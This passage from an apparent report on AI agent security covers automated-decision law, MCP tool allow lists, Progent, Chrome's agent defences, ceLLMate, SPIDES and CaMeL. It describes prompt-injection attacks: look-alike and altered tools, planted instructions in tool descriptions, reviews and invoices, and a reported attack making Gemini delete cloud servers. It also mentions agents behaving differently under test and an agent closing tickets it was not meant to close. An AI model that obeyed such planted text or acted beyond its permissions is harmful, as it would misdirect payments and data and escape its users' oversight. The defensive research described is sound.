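The Court required a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

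The Court also considered what would happen if the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision. The applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Splitting the work between two companies would have left the applicant without the protection Article 22 is supposed to provide.

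The judgment does not prohibit credit scoring, since Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. It set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly", and it relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings about how lenders behave. A score that a lender weighs lightly among many other facts may therefore fall outside the ruling. The advice at Amazon would also fall outside it, because Article 22 covers certain decisions about individuals, not changes to a website.

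Later EU law has added to this protection. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), the Court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 left the text of Article 22 unchanged but added a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, including decisions in which a person takes part.

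In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft lists the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and specifies that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the question in the SCHUFA case would remain relevant. The proposal will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

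### A test of advisory status

The Court looked at what lenders did with the score and gave little weight to SCHUFA's description of its own role. An organisation can examine its AI tools in the same way by asking two questions about an input:

1. Would the outcome have differed if the input had been different?
2. Did anyone check the input independently before acting on it?

If the outcome would have been the same without the input, the input was advisory in that decision. If the outcome would have differed and nobody checked the input, it was decision-influencing, whatever the organisation called it, and using it that way required permission. Confirming the input against an authorised source is a form of endorsement, and the decision then rests on that source.

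Amazon says the engineer followed the tool's advice and mentions no independent check, so different advice would presumably have led to a different action. On the available evidence, both the advice and the wiki from which the tool inferred it were decision-influencing.

A check is independent only if it does not rely on the input it is meant to test. Rereading the wiki page would repeat the error, and so would asking a second AI tool that searches the same wiki. The engineer could instead examine the system's current configuration or ask the team that runs it. In the invoice case, the clerk should compare the recommended account number with the supplier register.

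The first question can have a misleading answer when several sources repeat the same claim. If a help page had copied the outdated instruction from the wiki, correcting the wiki alone might not have changed the tool's advice, but that would not make the wiki's claim harmless. The question should therefore cover the claim wherever it appears.

For a single past decision, answering the first question often requires a guess. An organisation can get better evidence by putting known errors into an AI tool's advice, in a test environment that cannot change live systems, and counting how many its staff catch. Approval rates are a poor substitute. Ginac cites Amazon's 2024 report that developers shipped 79% of the automatically generated code reviews from its Q Developer agent without further changes, and notes that an unmodified change may have been correct. A high rejection rate can also mislead.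 In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants accepted most of the wrong advice even though they overrode the AI in 30.5% of all trials.

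## Tool allow lists: the Model Context Protocol and the six-agency guidance of 2026

Copilot and Amazon's AI tool both went wrong because of text they had read. Every tool also gives an agent text to read, in its description, results and error messages, so an organisation that approves a tool also approves a source. Organisations tend to treat tool approval separately, as a question of what an agent may do. They draw up an allow list, and the host program refuses calls to any tool that isn't on it.

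### How an agent learns about a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, after a fourfold increase in 2026.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools. A client inside the agent's host program requests a list of them from the server. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry in the list contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its parameters (the values it accepts). The November 2024 version, Model Context Protocol (2024), already defined a tool by these three items. The client puts the entries into the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the tool's name and the values to the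 server and passes the result back to the model.

For the invoice agent, a server might offer a tool named "look_up_supplier", with the description "Returns a supplier's registered bank account" and one parameter, the supplier's name. The model usually receives no other information about the tool. It has no access to the code, so it cannot check whether the account number comes from the finance department's register.

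A tool's description has to influence whether and how the model calls that tool, because otherwise the model would not know when to use it. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests, for example, that a shopping tool's description should state how long a basket lasts, so that the model can consider this before creating one. A description should not influence other decisions, such as whom to pay. However, the client puts descriptions into the same context as everything else, so the model may see a calendar tool's description while it prepares a payment.

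The specification also recommends passing error messages to the model so that it can correct a failed call, for instance by changing a date that is in the past. A hostile server could use an error message to tell the model to do something else.

The specification leaves most decisions about approval to the client. It recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call and should see its input values before the client sends them. A server may also list only the tools that the caller has permission to use. This helps when the server's operator is honest, but an attacker who runs a server can list any tools they choose.

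### Look-alike, persuasive and altered tools

Open catalogues let anyone publish a tool, and MCP requires little proof of who published it. Tool names only need to be unique within one server, so two servers can both offer a tool called "search". The specification recommends that clients add a server identifier to each tool name, but warns against using the name a server gives itself, since another server may use the same one.

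*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a hypothetical attack that exploits this. An attacker copies the name, description, parameters and claimed publisher of a trusted document scanner. The user then sees two identical entries, or the client removes one as a duplicate and happens to keep the attacker's. The false scanner sends every document it processes to the attacker and may report that it found no personal data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six government agencies, calls publishing such look-alikes "squatting".

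A tool can get chosen without imitating another one. Its publisher can describe it as "official" or "secure" without evidence, and the six agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The false package description in Louck and colleagues' experiment exploited a similar weakness.

A tool's description can also contain planted instructions, a form of indirect prompt injection. The text enters the context when the client lists the tools, so it can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. An allow list that only blocks calls to unapproved tools would not prevent this, so the client also has to remove those tools from the tool list before the model reads it.

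Approval can stop protecting the user if the tool later changes. In another invented example from Bhatt and colleagues, a user approves a wallpaper tool that needs internet access and permission to change the desktop. Weeks later, its publisher changes the server code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The name and version number stay the same, and the client does not ask for approval again. Security researchers call this a "rug pull".

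An MCP server should notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but a dishonest server can choose not to. Clients may also keep a copy of the list for as long as the server allows, according to the preview of the July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The wallpaper attack would not trigger a notification in any case, because the entry on the list did not change.

### Registries, reviews, pinned versions and signatures

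A registry records which tools an organisation has accepted and where they came from. If it identifies each server by something an attacker cannot copy, such as a cryptographic key, it protects against look-alikes like the false document scanner, which would pass a check of names alone.

Before a tool enters the registry, someone should review its description, its permissions and, where possible, its code. The reviewer can also replace the publisher's description with a neutral one. Because a review covers only what the reviewer saw, organisations often pin the approval to one version and review each new version separately. Pinning works well for software the organisation installs itself, because nobody else can change the installed copy without breaking in. It works less well for a remote server, because the operator can change the code without changing the version number. Pinning can also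 keep a known flaw in use until someone reviews the repaired version.

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP that lets the client detect changed definitions. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), the publisher uses a private key to sign the tool's full definition, including its version and the permissions it needs. The client checks the signature with the publisher's public key and then compares the definition with any earlier approval:

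- If the tool is new or has a higher version number, the client asks the user to approve it.
- If the version number is the same, the client compares a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the definition, with the one it stored. If they differ, it asks the user again.
- If the version number is lower than the approved one, the organisation's policy determines whether the client allows the tool, shows a warning or blocks it.

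The false document scanner would fail the signature check, because the attacker does not have the real publisher's key. A signed tool can still be harmful, though, if its publisher is dishonest.

The signature also covers the definition, not the running code. A publisher can add a fingerprint of the interface through which the tool exchanges data, so that a changed interface requires new approval. But the wallpaper tool could start uploading documents without changing its interface. Zhou and Zhang likewise note that a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and parameters stay the same. They suggest "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool may send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. The host program could compare this list with its policy before each call.

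A dishonest publisher would leave the uploads out of an effect contract, so the organisation also needs to restrict what the program can reach while it runs. Zhou and Zhang cite AgentBound, a system that confines MCP server processes. If the wallpaper tool ran on the user's own computer, such confinement could keep it out of the documents folder.

Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code for ETDI but reported no measurements of how many attacks it stops. They expect adoption to be difficult, because publishers would have to manage signing keys and client developers would have to build the checks. Users would also have to read requests for renewed approval, and many will probably accept them without reading if they appear after every minor update.

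### Limiting tools to the task

Even a carefully reviewed list may contain more tools than a task needs. A finance department might approve dozens of tools, but its invoice agent needs only the three that read invoices, look up suppliers and make payments. If the host program removes the others during the task, their descriptions cannot influence the model and a planted instruction cannot make the model call them.

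Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a defence of this kind in *Progent*, in which a model chooses the necessary tools before the agent starts work. The defence stopped fewer attacks than their own system and left more legitimate tasks unfinished. They attribute this to the fact that each tool is either allowed or blocked entirely. The invoice agent, for example, must keep its payment tool, which will then accept any account number. To prevent a payment to the wrong account, the host program has to check the values in each call.

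### A Progent policy for the invoice agent

Progent checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that no rule covers. It makes this decision with ordinary program logic, so persuasive text cannot change it.

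When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do or return an error message. By default, it returns a message that explains the refusal and restates the user's task, so the agent can continue with other tools or values.

For the payment of 8,400 euros, a policy in slightly simplified notation could look like this:

```
Company rules, the same for every task
  forbid pay when { not (account in [accounts in the register]) }
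  forbid pay when { not (amount <= 20000) }

Task rules, written from the clerk's request
  allow read_invoice     when { supplier == "Named supplier" }
  allow look_up_supplier when { supplier == "Named supplier" }

Task rule, added after the agent has read both sources
  allow pay when { account == "Registered account"
                   and amount == 8400 }
```

Staff write the company rules by hand, and no task rule can override them. A language model writes the first task rules from the clerk's request, before it receives any outside content. At this point, the agent can read the invoice and the supplier's entry in the register but cannot pay anyone.

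After each tool call, Progent may update the task rules in three steps. A model first judges, without seeing the call's result, whether the call could require an update, so that text in the result cannot affect this judgment. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then compares the new policy with the old one.

Shi and colleagues write A(P) for the set of all calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing one permitted account number with another therefore counts as an expansion, even though the number of permitted accounts stays the same.

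The payment rule expands the agent's permissions, because the earlier task rules did not allow payments. The company can configure Progent to approve new reading permissions automatically and to send payment rules to a person. Here, that person should be a manager, because the company's policy requires a manager's approval for payments above 5,000 euros. The manager would see the exact account and amount, and the approval would cover only those values.

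Suppose the invoice contains a forged account number and, as a result, the model that writes the policy drafts a rule allowing payment to that account. Progent sends the rule to the manager for approval. Even if the manager approves it by mistake, the first company rule blocks the payment because the account is not in the register.

The result depends on how narrow the initial rules are. If the first task rules had allowed a payment of 8,400 euros to any account, a misled model could propose limiting payments to the forged account. The new policy would allow fewer calls than the old one, so it would take effect without approval. Progent guarantees that permissions do not grow unnoticed, but it cannot check whether they were initially too broad or whether it has narrowed them to the right value. Only the company rule would then stop the payment, and it would not help if the attacker had picked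 the account of another registered supplier.

The company rule in the example also contains a copy of the register's account numbers, which will become outdated unless someone updates it together with the register. The rules test each call separately and do not count calls, so the agent could make the approved payment twice. An update could remove the payment rule after the first payment, but the model might not make one. Shi and colleagues include sending an email among the actions that do not require an update, and a payment may look similar. The time and call limits in Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy directly address repeated payments.

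### What Progent achieved in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten kinds of agent. In both, attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. Except where marked in the table, GPT-4o wrote the task rules and Progent approved every expansion automatically. The researchers chose automatic approval to represent a careless user.

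| Test | Model running the agent | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy never updated | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, human review of every expansion | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
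| ASB, rules written by hand | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 0% |

With GPT-4o, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Few attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta-SecAlign-70B even without Progent, which suggests that an outside check has fewer attacks to stop when the model itself is more resistant. Progent still prevented most of the attacks that got past these two models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 with newer models.

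Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human reviewer would not face constant interruptions. The 0% result with human review assumes a careful reviewer who refuses unrestricted access to sensitive tools and rejects malicious recipients. Participants in the experiments on AI advice often accepted wrong answers, so real reviewers would probably approve some expansions they should refuse.

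The researchers also tried attacks aimed at Progent itself, such as planted text telling the model to widen the policy. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that updates based on hostile tool results may loosen the rules, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The approval step limits the first problem if someone uses it to refuse bad expansions.

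Most of the failures on ASB came from attackers' tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. These tools seemed relevant to the task, so the model included them in the policy. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. A registry supplies that knowledge, which is a good reason to use one together with checks on arguments.

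Some attacks fall outside Progent's scope. The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because booking that hotel is within the permissions the task requires. Progent also does not check the text of an answer, so while it could stop an agent from emailing a confidential file, it could not stop the agent from misleading an employee with false information in a report.

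### The six-agency guidance

Government agencies have begun to recommend many of the same controls. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced the release of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 30 April 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

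The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. An agent that pays invoices of 8,400 euros would seem to go against this advice. The document illustrates the risk with a hypothetical procurement agent that has wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent, while the logs show only the trusted agent's activity.

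The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an allow list that gives the name and version of each approved tool, with regular checks that the listed versions are still secure. They also recommend a trusted registry of third-party components, and tool descriptions that follow a consistent format and avoid persuasive language. Organisations should check what tools return and log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

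These recommendations match the main risks of open catalogues fairly well. The registry helps against look-alike tools, the list of versions against unreviewed updates, and the neutral format for descriptions against advertising. But the format governs only style, so a description can follow it and still be false. Someone still has to compare each description with what the tool does.

The agencies also warn that an incomplete or outdated allow list may give agents access beyond their intended privileges. An outdated list can still include a tool that has become unsafe. A missing entry, however, should reduce access, because a true allow list blocks anything not on it. By "incomplete", the agencies may mean lists that name a tool but omit limits on its use, such as a list that lets the invoice agent make payments but doesn't restrict whom it can pay.

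### The support-ticket scenario

An approved tool can still cause harm if the system authorises it once and then keeps reusing that decision. The agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and calls internal tools to retrieve account information. The organisation running the agent adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly examining its permissions, and grants it broad access when the system starts.

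An attacker later takes over the scheduling component. The agent still relies on the authorisation decisions it stored at start-up, so the attacker can reach sensitive account-management functions that should require a check for each request. The organisation has also failed to separate its agents properly, so the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, gains access to data and manipulates payments.

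The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation for every request through a central policy service, and issuing credentials for sensitive actions only when an agent needs them. In the scenario, a fresh check would help if the organisation had discovered the takeover and withdrawn the component's permissions. It would also help if the rules restricted the requests themselves, for instance by refusing account changes that no support ticket calls for. But if the rules still gave the scheduling component broad access, each new check would wrongly approve its requests, so the organisation would also have to narrow the permissions.

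A list of approved versions might not have stopped the attack either. The organisation had accepted the component, and an attacker who controls a remote service can change its behaviour under the same version number. The organisation could have limited the damage by giving the component access only to calendars and by keeping the billing agents separate.

The MCP release of July 2026 makes it easier to build checks on each request. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries its own information about the client, and the server no longer keeps a protocol-level session. The specification also treats credentials as part of the request rather than the connection. A tool can still return a reference, such as a shopping basket number, for the agent to use in later calls. The specification advises servers that identify their callers to check on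 every call whether the caller may use the reference. However, a host program can still store its own "allow" decision and reuse it later.

### What the guidance leaves open

The agencies give detailed advice on tools but much less on the data that tools return. They write that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". For this, they recommend giving the model a clear order of priority among instructions and supplying relevant information through retrieval. Elsewhere, they recommend filters for planted instructions and checks on inputs. They do not provide a scheme for sorting sources by the decisions each may influence.

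A general trust level could not replace such a scheme. The invoice agent in the earlier table has to accept an invoice's amount but not its account number, and a single trust level would treat both the same way.

The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. But they ask the agent itself to judge how far to trust data sources. A model that planted text has already misled is poorly placed to do this. Retrieval can add to the problem, as when Copilot's retrieval system put a stranger's email next to confidential files.

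An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI gives broadly similar guidance. It advises agencies to give agents only the tools they need, with clear permissions and limits, and to connect them through approved interfaces. It also asks agencies to list the protocols their agents require, and mentions MCP as an example. Its statement on tools does not cover pinned versions or the wording of tool descriptions, which the six-agency guidance addresses more specifically.

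The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends "bounded autonomy", or explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. It advises giving agents read-only access at first where possible, and granting permission to make changes only for the step that needs it. It also advises departments to reassess the risks whenever an agent's tools or data sources change.

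One of the Canadian case studies shows that a permitted action can have an effect nobody meant to permit. A service agent is meant only to draft replies to clients and route their cases. During a busy period it begins to close tickets, because some of the ticketing system's reply and routing actions also mark a case as resolved. An allow list drawn up without checking the effects of these actions would have permitted the closures too. The guide's solution is a short list of permitted actions and an automatic pause whenever the agent tries to change a ticket's status.

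None of the three documents presents its advice on tools as a legal requirement. The Australian addendum states what agencies "should" do, and the six agencies make recommendations. The Government of Canada tells its departments to check separately whether their agent is subject to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making and to other obligations, such as those on privacy and human rights.

The Canadian guide is clearer than the six-agency guidance about outside text. It tells staff to treat such text as data to analyse, not as instructions to follow. This rule addresses planted instructions but does not settle which data an agent may use to set which values. A forged account number contains no instruction, so the invoice agent could treat the whole invoice as data and still pay the wrong account.

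## Chrome's browsing agent: limiting which websites it may read and act on

A browsing agent operates a web browser for its user, opening pages, filling in forms and clicking buttons. An organisation can list in advance the few tools its invoice agent needs, but it can rarely do the same for the websites a browsing agent will need. Someone who asks for a cheap T-shirt doesn't know which shops sell one, and the agent finds out only by reading search results and following links. Every page it opens adds text to its prompt and can influence what it does next.

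Browsers already separate websites through the same-origin policy, which generally stops code from one origin (the protocol, host name and port in a web address, so roughly one website) from reading data from another. A hostile page therefore cannot read the bank account open in the next tab. A browsing agent weakens this separation in normal use, because it reads one site and types into another while the user is logged in to both.

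### Google's design for Chrome

Google published its design for Chrome's agent on 8 December 2025 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). Chrome builds a separate allow list for each task and extends it as the task proceeds. The list has two parts, which Google calls origin sets. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. This means that data from the sites it reads can reach only the sites it may act on.

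The planner, which is the main Gemini model, proposes the sites, and a separate gating function decides whether each one is relevant to the task. The gate receives no untrusted web content, so text on a page cannot influence it directly, though it can still influence which sites the planner proposes. The gate also checks any new site that a page redirects the agent to. A fixed rule restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because an address can itself carry private data to an outsider.

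Another component, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The critic is also a Gemini model, but it receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered page content. If it rejects an action, the planner receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

Chrome's agent also needs the user's confirmation before it opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a stored password. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. A classifier scans each page for planted instructions.

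Google did not build all of this at once. Its first version tracked only the read-writable set. Parker does not explain whether this left reading unrestricted or meant that the agent could also act on every site it could read. Google released the agent, under the name "auto browse", in late January 2026. It has since extended the feature to paying subscribers in India, where users must approve sensitive actions, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

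### A T-shirt for under 25 euros

In a hypothetical task, a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt that costs less than 25 euros and is recommended in a magazine's buying guide. The table shows how the full design should handle it.

| What happens | Which check applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The planner proposes opening the magazine's guide. | The gate finds the guide relevant, but only for reading. | Chrome admits the magazine as read-only. |
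| An advert in the guide loads from another site. | The advertiser's site is in neither set. | The model does not see the advert. |
| The planner proposes a shop from the guide. | The gate finds that the task requires acting there. | Chrome admits the shop as read-writable. |
| Planted text in the guide makes the planner propose the user's webmail. | The gate finds no connection between webmail and the task. | Chrome refuses the site. |
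| The planner proposes adding a gift card to the basket. | The critic finds that this does not serve the user's goal. | The planner has to propose something else. |
| The shop asks for a login. | Signing in with a stored password requires confirmation. | Chrome asks the user. |
| The T-shirt is in the basket. | A purchase is a sensitive action. | The agent asks for permission or lets the user pay. |

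The refusal in the fourth row depends on the task. If the user had asked for the T-shirt that a friend recommended by email, admitting the webmail site would have been justified. The agent could then have read every message it opened there, including one from a stranger. But a gate that is too strict interrupts legitimate tasks. Google expected to adjust the gate after seeing how people used the agent.

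### What a rule about whole sites cannot see

The shop's page contains the shop's own prices, customer reviews and perhaps the user's saved address. All of this comes from one origin, so Chrome's sets apply to it equally. Removing the shop from the sets would protect the agent from malicious instructions in a review, but would also make the task impossible.

Google acknowledges the danger. Parker says user reviews may contain planted instructions, and Chrome later gave developers a similar warning about WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to browser agents. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports that even a trusted tool can return hostile text if its output includes comments or reviews.

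The critic covers part of this gap. If a review contains an instruction to change the account's email address, the critic can reject the action because it has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt. But a false review may instead lead the planner to choose a worse T-shirt for 24 euros. Buying it fits the goal, so the critic, which doesn't see the review, is unlikely to reject it. The user would see the purchase before paying, but might not see why the agent chose that T-shirt.

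### Tests of the deployed agent

Two outside groups have tested Chrome's agent, though neither measured how often the gate or the critic makes a mistake. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined seven browsers with built-in or added agents in late January and early February 2026. When asked to summarise a page, Chrome with Gemini also read frames (parts of the page) that came from other sites. Under the full design, the model should see such frames only if their sites are on the list. The test may have used the simpler first version, or the sets may not apply when a user only asks for a summary.

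Roesner and Kohlbrenner also put a plain instruction on a page and asked each agent to do what the page said. Gemini refused, but they stress that a more sophisticated instruction might succeed. They demonstrated a working cross-site data theft on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, but on Chrome they found only the preconditions for one. They advise people to avoid agentic browsers for now.

According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, researchers at the security company Zenity told the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that they had made Gemini in Chrome delete rented cloud servers. They had planted text in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, all of which can reach an agent through sites the user trusts. SC Media does not report which of Chrome's layers of defence failed, but the agent should have paused for the user's approval because deleting servers is a consequential action.

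Chrome still did best of the five products Zenity tested. The researchers could not make it tamper with the user's local files and struggled to make it open a malicious address. Google patched every flaw they reported and has since released newer Gemini models.

Google also tests auto browse on thousands of simulated websites, which its paper *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes. The sites appear to have real addresses, because an agent that suspects a test may behave differently. Engineers can plant instructions in a page's text, images or hidden labels at any step of a task. These tests can reveal weaknesses before release, but because Google runs them, they are not independent evidence that the protections work.

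### ceLLMate: rules on web requests

The research system ceLLMate (Meng, Feng and colleagues, *CELLMATE*, 2025) restricts what an agent may do within a site. A rule about clicks would be hard to write, because a click may open an email or delete it, depending on the button. But an action that changes something on a website normally sends a request to the website's server, and that request has a definite meaning, such as "place this order".

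The website's owner publishes an "agent sitemap", a list that matches web requests to named actions. The owner or another trusted party also writes rules for these actions. Before the agent opens any page, a language model selects the rules that the user's task requires and fills in values such as a spending limit. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then checks every web request against the confirmed rules.

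For the T-shirt, the rules could let the agent view and change the basket and place an order of at most 25 euros. The agent could still place several such orders, so ceLLMate can also count order requests and permit only one. The extension has to read the basket's total from the page, and it may be out of date just after the agent changes a quantity, so ceLLMate slows the agent down to give the page time to update.

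Meng and colleagues tested how well Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 selected rules. Newer models have since replaced all three. The models chose exactly the right rules in at least 94% of tasks for each type of website. Values were harder, and in the 32 shopping tasks that needed them, the models got both rules and values right in 81% to 97% of cases. The user's confirmation matters because a wrong spending limit could cost the user money.

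To test enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They replaced the model with scripts that attempted 12 harmful actions on GitLab, a site for sharing program code, while the rules permitted only reading and writing issues (reports about a project). ceLLMate blocked all 12. In a separate speed test, it increased the time taken by a series of page loads by 7.25% to 15%.

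All 12 attacks required a forbidden action, so the result shows that ceLLMate enforces its rules, but not that the rules cover every harm. An agent allowed to post comments could still post a harmful one. ceLLMate also does not track what led the agent to make a request, so an order for the T-shirt in the false review would go through if it cost less than 25 euros.

ceLLMate also demands more from the user at the start. It rejects a request to buy a coffee maker unless the user names the shop, because it fixes the permitted sites before the agent begins. Chrome's gate can admit a shop that the agent discovers halfway through, which suits open-ended tasks better but requires a new judgment each time.

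### SPIDES: labels on parts of a page

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) can treat a price and a review on the same page differently. The user lists the websites whose owners they trust. Those owners give the parts of their pages an integrity label, which marks content as trusted or untrusted, and a list of who may read them. On a shop's page, the price would be trusted and public, a review untrusted and public, and the saved card number readable only by the user and the shop. Everything on an unlisted website counts as untrusted.

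The agent initially receives the price but only placeholders for the review and the card number. It can send a placeholder to a second model that has no tools, and it gets the answer back as another placeholder. It can also reveal the hidden text, but from then on everything the agent does counts as influenced by that text. FIDES, an earlier system, tracks influence in a similar way.

SPIDES then applies two conditions to the agent's actions:

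- **Trusted action:** nothing untrusted has influenced the action or the values it uses.
- **Permitted flow:** the receiving website s may read both the data that the agent sends and everything the agent has seen so far. If R(data) and R(context) are the permitted readers of each, then s ∈ R(data) ∩ R(context).

Opening pages, clicking and submitting forms on a trusted website must meet the first condition, because these actions may use the user's account. Typing without submitting, and any of these actions on an untrusted website, need to meet only one of the two conditions. If an action doesn't meet the required condition, SPIDES asks the user. It always blocks tools that run arbitrary code, because it cannot predict their effects.

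So if the agent reads the reviews before choosing a T-shirt, SPIDES asks the user before the agent clicks "add to basket". The false review can still influence the choice, but the agent cannot act on it without the user's approval.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites they built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They compared it with two other defences. SOPGuard, from *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), requires approval when the agent moves data between sites, and UCM hides content the website's owner marks as written by users. The ranges in the table cover five models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5).

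| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57–96% | 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53–73% | 58–93% |
| UCM | 5–7% | 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67–86% |

In most of the attacks, the researchers let the attacker dictate the agent's next actions once hostile text reached the model. The attack rates therefore show what each defence stops after the model has failed. They do not estimate how often planted text would mislead the models.

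SOPGuard had eliminated violations of the same-origin policy in its developers' tests, but 26 of the 56 attacks in this comparison stayed within one site. In one of them, a private message on a social network contained an instruction for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The attack succeeded in all 25 runs with SOPGuard and in none with SPIDES. SOPGuard also interrupted harmless work. When a task required comparing a discount on one site with the regular price on another, SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES needed none in 21 of 25. The comparison did not include Chrome, whose critic and confirmations might have stopped some attacks that SOPGuard missed.

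UCM stopped every attack that relied on planted instructions, but the six that relied on false data succeeded 43% to 63% of the time. UCM lets its second model pass limited answers, such as a number, back to the agent without tracking their influence, so a false number can determine what the agent does.

SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed that users always recognise unsafe requests, but real users do not always do so. The second model also raised the estimated cost per task from $0.17–$0.66 without a defence to $0.37–$1.42.

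The 0% result also requires correct labels, which the researchers wrote themselves for their test websites. On the open web, website owners would have to supply the labels and update them as pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for blind users. A shop that mistakenly labelled its reviews as trusted would let a hostile review steer the agent again. Even correct labels cannot distinguish two people on the same website, so SPIDES might let the agent send a private message to the wrong person. Chrome's origin sets are coarser, but they need no labels from website owners.

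## CaMeL: fixing the plan before any untrusted data is read

In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, the model that plans the agent's actions must finish the plan before the agent reads any outside data, so an email or an invoice cannot add a step. The design builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison.

### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) divides an assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between the two.

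Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model directs the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores it as VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller show VAR2 to the user. A planted instruction in the email may spoil the summary, but it never reaches the model that can call tools.

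Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text through to the privileged model.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL, identifies a further weakness. In its example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. The privileged model can plan the right steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. If someone has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

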